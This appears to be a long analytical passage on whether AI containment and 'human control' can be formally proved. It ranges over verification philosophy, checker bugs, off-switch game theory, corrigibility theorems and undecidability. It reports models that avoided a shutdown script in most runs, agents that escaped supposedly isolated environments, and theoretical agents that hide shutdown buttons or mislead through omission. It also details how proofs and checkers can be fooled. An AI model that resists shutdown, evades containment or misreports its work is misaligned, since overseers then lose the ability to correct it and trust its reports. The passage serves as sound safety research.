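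Simulation can't reveal something the model leaves out, such as the moon, because it runs the program against that same model. Only use in the real world tests whether the model matches it, and Smith pointed out that nobody could fully test a missile defence system without a nuclear war. A state that wants to show that its most capable AI can't escape has a milder form of this problem. It can attack its own containment as often as it likes, but only with the attackers it has today.

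### Fetzer and his critics

James Fetzer, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota, drew the harsher conclusion in *Program verification* (1988) that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, and people know how physical processes behave only from experience.

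Ten computer scientists attacked Fetzer's article in a letter of March 1989, headed *Editorial Process Verification*. They called it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that he had set up a straw man, because researchers in the field had carefully described the limits of their proofs. Fetzer answered that absolute verification is conclusive but can't apply to physical systems, while relative verification can apply to them but is never conclusive. In response to the straw man charge, he cited Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, who had written that people could in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text.

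The logician Jon Barwise clarified the dispute later that year in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. He argued that a proof about a model supports a conditional claim about the real system: if the model fits the system closely enough, the theorem corresponds to a fact about it. People usually can't prove that the model fits, but they can have good evidence that it does. The same is true of all applied mathematics, and Barwise thought that models of computers were better than most, since people build computers and know how they work. He warned against forgetting that the model and the system are different, which he called the Fallacy of Identification. A government would commit this fallacy if it announced that its AI cannot reach the internet when it had proved this only for a diagram of the system.

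The critics' positions differed. Barwise reports that Bevier and two co-authors wanted to treat program verification as a physical science that makes very accurate predictions. John Dobson and Brian Randell thought that its supporters had oversold it, and that a failure can refute the hypothesis "this program will execute correctly" but nobody can prove it. Nancy Leveson, who had signed the letter against Fetzer, later wrote in a column quoted on egdaylight's blog that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". Smith had said nearly the same thing in 1985.

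Fetzer was right that a theorem alone can't establish how a physical machine will behave, but that doesn't mean the theorem is of little use. Paulson (2025) argues in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would give up testing altogether. Testing has its own weakness. A driver who tries a car on a dry road can guess how it will handle a hill, but a program that runs well in tests can still fail under one very specific condition. The developers of the verified kernel seL4 therefore combine proof with tests of the assumptions behind the proof, the versions it doesn't cover, the timing, and whether the verified interface is the one they meant to build.

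### Mars landers, viruses and chatbots

In 2024 an online critique applied this old dispute to the proposals of Tegmark, Omohundro and Dalrymple. Its example of formal verification at its best was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool to show that the landing software wouldn't fail because of errors in its own code. They had proved nothing about the landing, or about what would happen if a transistor broke. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failures in 100 missions from about 50 to about 40.

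The critique's next example is the machine that makes DNA to order. Predicting exactly what a new virus does to people would require simulating it inside a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A whole-body simulation would also need accurate starting data. Mapping one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so mapping a whole brain at the same level of detail would produce about 1.4 million petabytes.

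The critique also objected that, although anyone can check the logic of a proof about a DNA machine, they still need to know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof, with the same wiring and no hidden changes. Someone using a chatbot over the internet has no way to know this. The critique concluded that proofs about physical systems will always need intensive, continuous inspection, which advocates of treaty verification also propose.

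Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used program-testing tool, made a related argument in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He wants formal verification to be one of the methods used, but thinks many papers claim too much for it. He objects that adding a world model doesn't solve the problem, because the developer must then convince everyone that the world model is accurate. He would rather the developer spend that time directly examining which threats matter and why they would or wouldn't succeed. On DNA, he said the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

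Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified tools could take the place of capable AI agents. Suppose a company proves that a program only gives advice and never acts. A user can write a loop that repeatedly asks the program for the best next action and sends the answer to a robot. The program is still a tool, but the program and the loop together are an agent. Smith had made a similar point about refrigerators. An engineer can specify the temperature inside, but it's much harder to specify everything a customer might do, such as putting a plugged-in toaster on the shelf.

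### Replies from physics and design

One commenter replied that the critique is aimed at a stronger proposal than anyone had made, since a ban on known pathogens doesn't require simulating a body. This is a fair defence of the narrow guarantee, but Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a bound on the risk of harm from any sequence, which the reply doesn't defend.

Omohundro didn't defend the broader guarantee, and agreed that AI can't yet tell whether a DNA sequence is harmful. But he disputed the critique's claim that the natural sciences have no complete set of formal rules. He argued that physicists already have a complete set of fundamental laws for everyday conditions, away from black holes and extreme energies. Other commenters objected that nobody can calculate much from those laws alone. Engineers rely on separate approximations for fluids, metals and electronics, with measured constants.

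His reply about proof methods is better. A proof doesn't have to simulate anything. Take a mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k*, with position *x* and speed *v*. The law of motion is

> *m* · d*v*/d*t* = −*kx*

and the total energy is

> *E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*²

The energy's rate of change is *v*(*m* · d*v*/d*t*) + *kxv* = −*kxv* + *kxv* = 0, so the energy is constant. Since ½*kx*² can't exceed *E*, the mass always stays within √(2*E*/*k*) of the centre. For an energy of 1 joule and a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, that distance is 10 centimetres. The proof takes two lines, and Omohundro advises designing systems so that proofs like it exist. Showing that most existing systems are impossible to verify doesn't refute this advice. But someone can still push the mass, and the spring's equation can't rule that out.

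Omohundro pointed out that engineers build safe bridges by following known rules, and that a proof could certify that a design follows them. A commenter answered that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to fall could follow every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. Omohundro accepted that current practice probably wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries, and said this was why he wanted proofs that cover every action open to a specified class of attacker. Specifying that class is a serious difficulty between rivals, because the designer may be an AI that nobody trusts, working for a government that the other side doesn't trust either.

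The choice of model can also determine whether a property can be proved. In 2024, a container ship lost power and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. A commenter asked how anyone could have proved that the ship wouldn't lose power. The proof is trivial on a circuit diagram, because the power sources in circuit diagrams never fail, but hopeless at the level of basic physics. There are many levels in between, and none is obviously the right one.

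The earlier point about a foreign power company comes from a commenter whose own example was an ordinary database server. The commenter asked how a programmer would specify that a program never triggers an unknown flaw in a stranger's server. With the server's full code, the programmer could at least state the property as a list of states that the server must never enter, but nobody has the code for the whole internet. And if the programmer could list the unknown flaws, the owners could fix them. The commenter added that software is the easy case because it is exact, and that the same question about DNA and human biology is far harder.

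### What went wrong in verified systems

Fonseca and colleagues studied this gap in practice by reviewing and testing three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run across several computers (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. The causes were false assumptions, mostly at the points where verified code met unverified code, so most of the faults lay in the trusted base. The researchers found no errors in the protocols that the proofs covered.

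A 2026 experiment came out much the same way with AI on both sides. Ten AI agents had written a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, for any data under a gigabyte. kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes removing the theorems and documentation, so that the attacker wouldn't know the code was verified, and setting a Claude agent on it. After 105 million test runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code, and two faults outside it:

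- The part that reads archive files believed whatever size a file claimed to have, so a tiny file could make the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had written a specification for this part.
- Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs, reserved too little memory for certain huge requests. The proofs assume that the runtime works, so this fault was in the trusted base, and it affected every version of Lean up to that time.

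The theorem would hold even for a "compressor" that returned every file unchanged, provided the decompressor did the same. It also covers only files that the library itself has compressed, and an attacker will supply files made another way.

Paulson mentions the same pattern in CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language, where researchers found bugs only in the unverified parts. These results are good news for formal proof, since attackers have searched hard for errors in proved code and found errors elsewhere instead. But an attacker needs only one way in, which can be through any part of the system.

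Neural network verifiers have an additional weakness, which is arithmetic. Many of them treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, the gap between neighbouring numbers just above 16,777,216 is 2. Consider a network that computes

> *y* = (*x* + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

In exact arithmetic *y = x*, so a verifier could prove that *y* ≥ 0.5 whenever *x* lies between 0.5 and 1. On a real chip, the sum in brackets rounds back to 16,777,216, so *y* is 0 for every such *x*.

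Jia and Rinard (2021) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that attackers can use floating-point errors systematically. They found inputs that broke robustness claims a verifier had reported as proved, and they built networks that made another verifier give wrong answers. The fault is in the trusted base, because the verifier analyses a slightly different network from the one that runs. Hatfield-Dodds goes too far in *Formal Verification is Overrated* by saying that treating floating-point numbers as exact makes the conclusions completely irrelevant, since a verifier can allow for the worst possible rounding at every step. Doing so loosens the bounds and makes proofs harder to find.

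### When the checker is wrong

A certificate appeals to a suspicious state because a small program can check it. In the summer of 2026, people used AI to find several faults in checking programs of this kind.

Lean's kernel checks each step of a proof. On 22 July, its developers fixed a fault that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026). The fault did little damage because a malicious program could exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had cruder ways to cheat.

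Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Mathematicians have long suspected this is true, but nobody has proved it. Kumar produced the disproof with AI assistance, according to skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Openwall (2026) reports that both Lean's kernel and Nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it.

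The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that the two checkers, the kernel and Nanoda, had unrelated bugs, and that one proof could exploit both at once. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a clear report. But Leo de Moura, who created Lean, commented, "This is going to keep happening", because AIs are so good at exploiting such bugs.

This weakens the advice to use several checkers. If two checkers each accept one false proof in 1,000, at random and independently, they will both accept the same false proof only once in a million. That calculation is reasonable for honest mistakes, but a hostile prover can search for a proof that fools both. Extra checkers still help. The Lean Language Reference notes that some kernel faults could get past the recommended procedure unless users also ran an outside checker such as Nanoda. A state could improve its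 chances further by writing its own checker and keeping it secret, so that the other side could not test proofs against it, but fewer outsiders would then look for its bugs.

In September, the security company Trail of Bits found a different kind of fault, again while using GPT-5.6. Lean can work out the value of an expression from its logical definition or by running compiled code. For one function that extracts a piece of a text, the two methods disagreed about whether a certain piece was empty. Anything follows from a contradiction, and Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) uses this one to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel had worked correctly. The proof relied on the compiler, and Lean includes this in its list of the proof's assumptions, so anyone who read the list would have been warned.

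In all these cases the fault was in the trusted base. The developers could repair each fault, but a rival state that had accepted a certificate before the fault was found would have had reason to check it again.

### Errors that a proof preserves

Even if the checker, compiler and chip are perfect, the specification can still contain mistakes. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) discusses trust boundaries, the lines between the parts of a system that a designer trusts and the parts the designer doesn't. If the specification puts that line in the wrong place, a proof that the system meets the specification won't reveal the error. Suppose a specification treats every computer inside a company as trustworthy, and engineers prove that an agent sends files only to trustworthy computers. If an attacker controls one of those computers, the agent can send it every file without violating the theorem.

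When code fails its specification, an organisation can repair the code or weaken the specification until the proof succeeds. Weakening the specification is tempting because it is quicker, and under pressure to release a product it can look like ordinary engineering judgement. *After Cheap Discovery* recommends that organisations review changes to a specification as carefully as changes to code. It also gives a good reason to write specifications, which is that people have to state their trust boundaries before they build anything.

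*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes an attempt to make the trusted base as small as possible. AI agents built verified checkers for the output of solvers, which are programs that answer logical questions. People and independent reviewers examined every specification. The reviewers found defects that the agents' own tests had missed, including some in the published standards that the specifications were meant to follow.

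One defect, at a point where two trusted components read the same text, allowed a false proof to be accepted. The researchers concluded that any two such components need testing against each other. For example, if one program reads 04/05 as 4 May and another reads it as 5 April, each may be correct by its own rules, but a proof about one day will pass as a proof about the other.

Building two checkers for each format helped catch accidental errors, because the checkers disagreed where a single one would have failed unnoticed. But *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* warns that this duplication protects the proofs better than the specifications and reviews, where everyone involved can make the same mistake. The approach also still relied on compilers and other tools being correct, and no human had read the trusted code that parses the input.

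### Isolation that failed in 2026

At least twice in 2026, including in the break-in at Hugging Face, AI agents acted outside environments that their developers believed to be isolated. Nobody had formally verified those environments, so the incidents don't refute any theorem or show a weakness in any proof method.

These cases count against effect exclusivity, the assumption behind containment proofs that every effect of the agent passes through the verified interface. The developers had expert staff and strong reasons to get the isolation right, but they were still mistaken. If a state offers a proof about its containment software and supports the isolation assumption only with its engineers' confidence, a rival should give the claim less weight. The state could better support the assumption by listing every cable, account and shared service that connects the agent to anything else, and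 by letting the rival look for others, but not by improving the proof.

### How far engineering can go

Engineers can shrink the trusted base by verifying the layers underneath a program. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) does this for the design of a processor that controls which parts of memory each program may use. A central rule of such processors is that a program can never give itself more access than it already has. The work revealed around 30 bugs, nearly all in the protection features, and some let a program break that rule. One affected the bounds check on every memory read and write. Any software proof that assumed this processor worked would have relied on a faulty design. Ordinary simulation would have caught some of the bugs, but many of the subtler ones appear only when several instructions interact, and testers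 would probably have missed them.

Each such proof replaces an assumption with a theorem and a new assumption one level down. One proof removes the need to assume that the compiler is correct, the next does the same for the processor design, and eventually the only remaining assumption is about the physical chip. Someone has to measure whether the factory made the chip as designed and whether it still works when hot. Both questions are clear, and good instruments exist to answer them, so this side of the gap is technical. It also includes faults in runtimes, rounding and proof checkers.

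Outside the program, among networks, buildings and people, there is no design to verify. To prove that a model fits the world, a prover would need a mathematical description of the world to compare it with. That description would be another model, and someone would then have to prove that it fits. The fit therefore has to be checked by observation at some point. A single observation can show that a model is wrong, but it can't be shown to be complete however many observations agree with it.

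Observation is often enough to validate a model. Engineers who have measured the wind for 20 years can choose a safe margin for a drone, because gaps in their data don't affect how the wind blows. A capable AI trying to get out might look for such gaps, and the model would then be most likely to fail where nobody has tested it. People can close each gap they find, but they can't know whether any remain.

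The best use of Omohundro's advice may therefore be to change the system's environment to fit the model. An engineer who can't predict the wind can fly the drone indoors, and a developer who can't describe the internet can remove the network cable so that the model doesn't have to include a network. Inspectors can check that the cable is gone far more easily than they could check a model of everything it might have reached. As with narrow interfaces, the drawback is that the agent can do less.

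## Whether "under control" can be written as a provable property

Even with a perfect description of an AI system and its environment, a prover needs a property to prove. "Under human control" isn't one until someone defines it in terms of actions and states. The natural first step is to split it into parts: the people in control can stop the system; it follows their instructions; it doesn't gain money, computing power or copies of itself without authorisation; it doesn't deceive its overseers; and they can correct its mistakes.

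Researchers call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists people's attempts to correct it or turn it off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the idea in *Corrigibility* (2015). They focused on turning the system off, as has most of the mathematical work since.

### The off-switch game

Engineers can prove that a switch cuts the power when someone presses it. The proof is of little use if the system interferes, for example by disabling the switch or talking people out of pressing it, so theorists ask whether a system would gain anything by doing so.

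*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act immediately without asking the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. Switching off is worth 0.

Suppose the robot thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to the human. A perfect human allows the good plan and stops the bad one:

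> Act at once: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1
>
> Wait for a perfect human: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth

> 0.5 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.5 × *e* × (−8) = 5 − 9*e*

If the human errs 20% of the time, this comes to 3.2, so the robot still waits. At 45% it comes to 0.95, which is less than 1, so the robot bypasses the human. The change happens at an error rate of 4/9, or about 44%.

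Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse for the robot than acting, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out well or badly. But the robot's confidence matters as much as the human's skill. If the robot is 99% sure that the plan is worth +10, acting at once yields 9.82, and it will wait only for a human who errs less than about 0.8% of the time. A robot with no doubt waits only for a human who never errs. The researchers think ignoring the human is sometimes right, since a self-driving car shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler travelling alone. But a rival state has most to fear from a system that is confident and wrong, and such a system would ignore its overseers too.

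Making the machine more uncertain isn't a simple remedy. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a very uncertain robot keeps asking and gets little done. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), where the human and the machine each know things the other doesn't, giving either of them more information can make the machine wait more or less often. The machine can also be uncertain about the wrong thing. Soares and colleagues imagine a system that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction and doesn't know what produces it. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

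All these results depend on an assumption about the human. An engineer could prove that a robot with the beliefs in the first example waits for anyone who errs less than 44% of the time, but no proof about the robot shows that the person on duty is that reliable.

### How much a shutdown should be worth

Soares and colleagues start from an agent that maximises a fixed score. Its programmers give it one score for ordinary work and another for shutting down. The second score applies only after someone presses the shutdown button.

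Say the agent expects a reward of 10 from its work, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. Hiding the button prevents this but reduces the agent's reward by 1. If the agent gets a reward of 2 for being shut down, leaving the button alone yields 6 on average and hiding it yields 9, so the agent hides it. If it gets 30 for being shut down, leaving the button alone yields 20 on average, but an agent that can guarantee a press, for example by doing something alarming, gets 29 if doing so reduces its reward by 1.

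The obvious repair is to make both outcomes equally valuable. For each action *a* the agent might take beforehand, the programmers add a correction to the shutdown score:

> *f(a)* = E[work score | not pressed, *a*] − E[shutdown score | pressed, *a*]

Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down when someone presses the button and won't give up anything to make a press more or less likely. But the correction also compensates the agent for anything it loses in the shutdown case, so if it wrote the software for heavy machinery on a building site, it wouldn't accept any inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the button.

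The correction also makes the agent plan as if the button will never be pressed. Suppose the agent earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 on average. But if the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. Because the agent plans only for that case, it values the arm at 10 and builds it.

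Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that shuts down on request, neither prevents nor causes the request, makes sure anything it builds also obeys shutdown commands, and otherwise does its job well. They knew of no design that met all these requirements, and they weren't sure how to state some of them. An agent that must preserve its off switch above all else might spend all its time checking the switch. Even "shut down" is unclear for an agent in the middle of a construction project, because freezing the cranes could endanger people nearby, while taking everything down safely could keep parts of the agent running for days.

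Not everyone accepts the requirements either. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) defends building AI that wants to be shut down. If such an AI found a way to escape human control, it would switch itself off instead of harming anyone. It might manipulate people into pressing its shutdown button, but Goldstein thinks this problem is less serious than Soares and colleagues do. This disagreement is about which property to prove, so a prover can't settle it.

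### Thornley's theorems

In 2024, Elliott Thornley proved three theorems that apply to a wide range of possible AI designs. In them, "preferring" an outcome just means being disposed to choose it.

The first theorem concerns an agent that thinks at least one step ahead, has consistent preferences, and doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with its shutdown button. Such an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what will happen when it keeps running, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers what will happen after a shutdown.

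This matters because the second theorem suggests that a useful agent will usually have a preference about shutdown. For example, an agent that discovers facts might have a short run or a long one, with zero to five facts in each. It prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must prefer a long run with three facts to the short run with three, because it prefers that long run to the long run with two. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and by this reasoning the agent can lack a preference in at most six.

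The third theorem concerns patience. If the fact-finding agent would give up 50 facts now to get 101 at the next step, it would also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from getting those 101. More patient agents will give up more to influence whether the button is pressed, but an agent with no patience isn't much use.

The theorems may not apply to every agent, because they assume that when an agent has no preference between two outcomes, even a small improvement to one creates a preference. People often don't meet this assumption. Someone who can't choose between two careers may still be unable to choose after one offers slightly better pay. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in small grid games to have no preference between games of different lengths. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the agents picked among the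 available lengths almost at random and played nearly as well as possible within each.

Thorstad objects that there are often good reasons to run for longer, and an agent with no preference about how long it runs gives up the benefit. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 99. An ordinary agent learns to choose the long game, but an agent with no preference about length chooses each game half the time and averages 50 coins.

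Thorstad also objects to the first theorem, using his dog as an example. The dog wants to eat something disgusting on the pavement but drops it when told to, because the request changes its preference. In the same way, he argues, an urgent request to shut down gives an AI evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and an AI that respects people's wishes may care whether it has ignored a request. Thornley argues that developers couldn't be confident of training an AI to have a strong and general enough aversion to tampering, since it could also mislead people, make threats or build a decoy button. Thorstad replies that failing to do exactly what people want is very different from ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

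Thorstad makes a good case that Thornley's theorems don't make resistance inevitable. But a state claiming control needs to show that its system won't resist, and the system's obedience so far doesn't prove that.

### Five scores in order of priority

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, offers the most direct attempt at such a result. He first proves that no single score can make an agent corrigible in every environment that contains an off switch, a way for the agent to rewrite its own score, and disasters that the score mistakenly rewards. His agent therefore has five scores, with weights that give them this order of priority:

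1. waiting for a human's approval
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. keeping options open
5. doing its task

In a single round, an agent that maximises the weighted total exactly will always ask first, however poor the human's judgement, because it earns points for asking. With the human who errs 45% of the time, it would accept 0.95 instead of taking 1. Whether its obedience is beneficial still depends on the human. Nayebi proves that an obedient agent can do more harm than good, and that a disobedient one can be beneficial. To show that his agent helps people, he has to assume a vigilant human who switches it off whenever its plan would do worse than a shutdown. He builds on *Human Control* (2023), which counts an agent as solving a shutdown problem if the human's expected utility isn't negative. A rival might want separate proofs of obedience and benefit.

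Real agents take many steps and learn their scores imperfectly. Nayebi has a theorem for this case too, but its conditions are much more restrictive than they look. Let *γ* be the value the agent puts on a reward one step from now, compared with the same reward now. Each of three safety margins, which he calculates from the weights, must be greater than

> 2*Bγ*/(1 − *γ*)

where *B* is the sum of the first four weights plus the most that the task can add. One of the margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, and *B* is always more than four times the fourth weight, because the weights before it are larger. The condition can therefore hold only if 8*γ*/(1 − *γ*) is less than 1, which requires *γ* to be below 1/9. Such an agent barely plans ahead. By Thornley's reasoning it would make few sacrifices to avoid a shutdown anyway, and it wouldn't be very useful.

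The same theorem includes a meter, running from 0 to 1, for gradual loss of control. If nothing else goes wrong in *T* steps, the chance that the meter rises above a level *λ* is at most exp(−*λ*²/(2*T*)). For *T* = 10 and *λ* close to 1, that bound is about 95%, so it rules out very little.

### What the statements leave out

Formal statements do exist for all five parts of control, and some come with proofs:

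| Part of control | One formal statement | What researchers have proved |
|---|---|---|
| People can stop it | After an off signal it enters a shutdown state for good, and it never interferes with the signal | It shuts down under Soares and colleagues' correction; it also keeps the switch working in Nayebi's single round |
| It follows instructions | It proposes each action and waits for approval | Nayebi's single round, for any human |
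| It gains no unauthorised resources or copies | It makes only listed requests, and every agent it starts obeys the same rules | The list, at an interface; the rule for new agents only if the action that starts them enforces it |
| It doesn't deceive | Every sentence it sends is true | Nayebi's single round, in a small formal language |
| Its errors are recoverable | Its action leaves chosen measures of future options unchanged | Nayebi's single round, for the chosen measures |

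*The Veto Variable* (2026) also mentions a result about stopping an AI. Orseau and Armstrong showed that some learning algorithms can be interrupted repeatedly without the interruptions biasing what they learn. The guarantee covers only those algorithms and only what they learn in the long run.

A rule that an AI must wait for approval doesn't specify what it should do when instructions conflict. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues told 13 models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models received notice that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. Three models from 2025, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding an instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team later found that resistance disappeared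 in three leading models when the instruction also explained how to comply. Because the models had been told to finish the problems, it is debatable whether avoiding shutdown in the original experiment was disobedience. A specification of "under control" would have to settle every such conflict in advance.

An interface like Moon and Varshney's can block listed ways of acquiring resources or making copies, whatever the model outputs. Nayebi handles permitted copies by making the action that starts a new agent give it the same five scores. But an agent that writes ordinary software for a crane doesn't use that action, and someone would have to decide whether the software counts as its successor.

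The definition of deception is also too narrow because it misses misleading omissions. An agent that reports 99 passed tests and leaves out the one that failed has made only true statements. For today's language models, Nayebi suggests measuring truthfulness by factual accuracy, which tests whether a model gets its facts right more than whether it is candid. Soares and colleagues had warned that if an agent gains by misleading people, penalties will lead it to look for ways of misleading them that the definition doesn't cover. They would prefer an agent that has nothing to gain from misleading people.

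Nayebi measures whether errors are recoverable by averaging the change in several measures of what remains possible. Suppose there are four measures, and one is whether people can restore their files. Deleting the only backup changes that measure from 1 to 0, for an average change of 0.25. If nobody had included that measure, the average change could be zero. It could also be zero if the agent wrongly believed a second backup existed, because the calculation uses the agent's beliefs.

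### No checker for every program

Even if everyone agreed on the definitions, nobody could build a tool that applies them correctly to every possible program. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually halt or run forever. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite. For example, it would run forever if the prediction was that it would halt, so the prediction would always be wrong.

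Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, apply this to AI. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will harm people. Take any program *T* with any input *I*, and build a new program with two steps:

> 1. Run *T* on *I*, cut off from the outside world.
>
> 2. Harm someone.

The new program does harm exactly when *T* halts, because only then does it reach the second step. A perfect harm checker would therefore solve Turing's halting problem, which is impossible. Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others don't. "Stays under human control" would be such a property if someone defined it exactly.

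Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence. They define containment as predicting whether a program will do harm and blocking it only if it will. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) similarly describes the problem as one of recognising harmful intent ahead of time. A framework that refuses every request not on an approved list doesn't need to predict anything, so Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to it.

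A problem with no general solution can still have solvable cases. Alfonseca and colleagues use the example of busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before halting. When they wrote, there were about 40 programs with only five internal states that nobody could prove would halt or run forever. An online collaboration settled the last of the five-state programs in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. No single method can determine whether programs of every size halt.

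### Systems designed for proof

Omohundro's advice to design systems so that proofs exist also avoids the halting problem, since nobody then needs to verify arbitrary software. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) work this out for AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They start with components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Engineers could build an unlimited number of systems this way.

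Alfonseca and colleagues had rejected this reply in advance because they thought a superintelligence useful against epidemics or poverty would be too general for such restrictions. But writing a program in a general-purpose language doesn't make it impossible to verify. Engineers wrote seL4 in C and proved it correct, even though no checker can handle every C program. The theorem rules out a universal test, which a state doesn't need in order to make a claim about its own systems.

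A trained network of fixed size always stops and has a finite number of possible inputs. A computer could in principle check them all, so undecidability is not the obstacle to proving properties of such a network. Putting the network in a loop, as an agent framework does, can remove the guarantee that it stops, but a step counter like the sales agent's restores it.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) distinguishes two obstacles to verification. For systems with no limit on their domain, verification is undecidable. For finite hardware, it is decidable, but no known method can do it efficiently in general. This second obstacle is a technical gap, though it may be impossible to close.

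Nayebi claims to get around both obstacles. He proves that no general method can decide whether an agent altered by an attacker will ever stop being corrigible, but says that a fast randomised check can decide whether this will happen within a limited number of steps. He defines "safe" as having exactly zero chance of a violation. A fast check is unlikely to establish that, because an agent could draw 300 random bits and misbehave only if they solved a logic puzzle, and it can be very hard to determine whether such a puzzle has a solution. A fast check is more likely to show that violations are rare.

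Melo and colleagues also describe a filter that checks each output before it takes effect, as the gatekeeper does in Dalrymple and colleagues' framework. But the filter needs a program that can judge every output, and they acknowledge that defining this program is the main difficulty. Designing an AI so that its properties can be proved therefore does not close the conceptual gap, except for rules simple enough to program.

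Good behaviour in training doesn't prove that an AI is under control. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed in 2023 that training is equally likely to give an agent any goal consistent with that training. They described new situations in which most such goals would lead the agent to avoid shutdown. Thorstad answers that models don't learn this way, and that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake, for example, is also unlikely to steal an albino one. That is a reasonable expectation, but not a proof. *The Veto Variable* says that no result yet settles whether training tends to produce agents that accept correction or agents that protect their goals.

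### Losing control without a violation

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that present trends and incentives alone could cause people to lose influence over the main systems of society, even if AI improves only in small steps and no AI is openly hostile. They think this could be an existential catastrophe, and that preventing it would take regulation, international coordination and new basic research.

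Suppose a country puts an AI adviser in each of 1,000 government offices, and every adviser has all five parts of control. At first, officials reject one recommendation in five. The advisers are usually right, so the offices stop hiring people who could do the work themselves, and ten years later officials reject one in a thousand. No adviser has disobeyed anyone or lied, and the off switches still work, but switching the advisers off would stop pension payments and hospital deliveries.

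*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption. A financial crisis, a war or a public backlash might interrupt that progress and give people a reason to take decisions back. The scenarios are possible, but nobody has shown that they are likely. A state that claims its AI *will remain* under control still has to address them.

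Nayebi's meter shows how hard it would be to turn this into a property of one system. In his definition, a corrigible agent takes only actions that raise the meter no more than doing nothing would, and the designer decides how much each action raises it. When an adviser answers a question correctly, the official becomes slightly less likely to work out the next answer alone. If the designer counts this as a tiny loss of control, the adviser may never answer anything. If the designer counts it as zero, the meter will still read zero when nobody in the office can do the job. On a national meter, 1,000 advisers that each raised it by 0.001 could also move it from 0 to 1 without any of them standing out in an audit.

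A government could measure some of this directly. It could count how often officials overrule the machines, or make each office work without them for one week a year. These measures test people and institutions, and the government would have to keep using them for as long as it claimed that the AI was under control.

### Whether the parts add up to control

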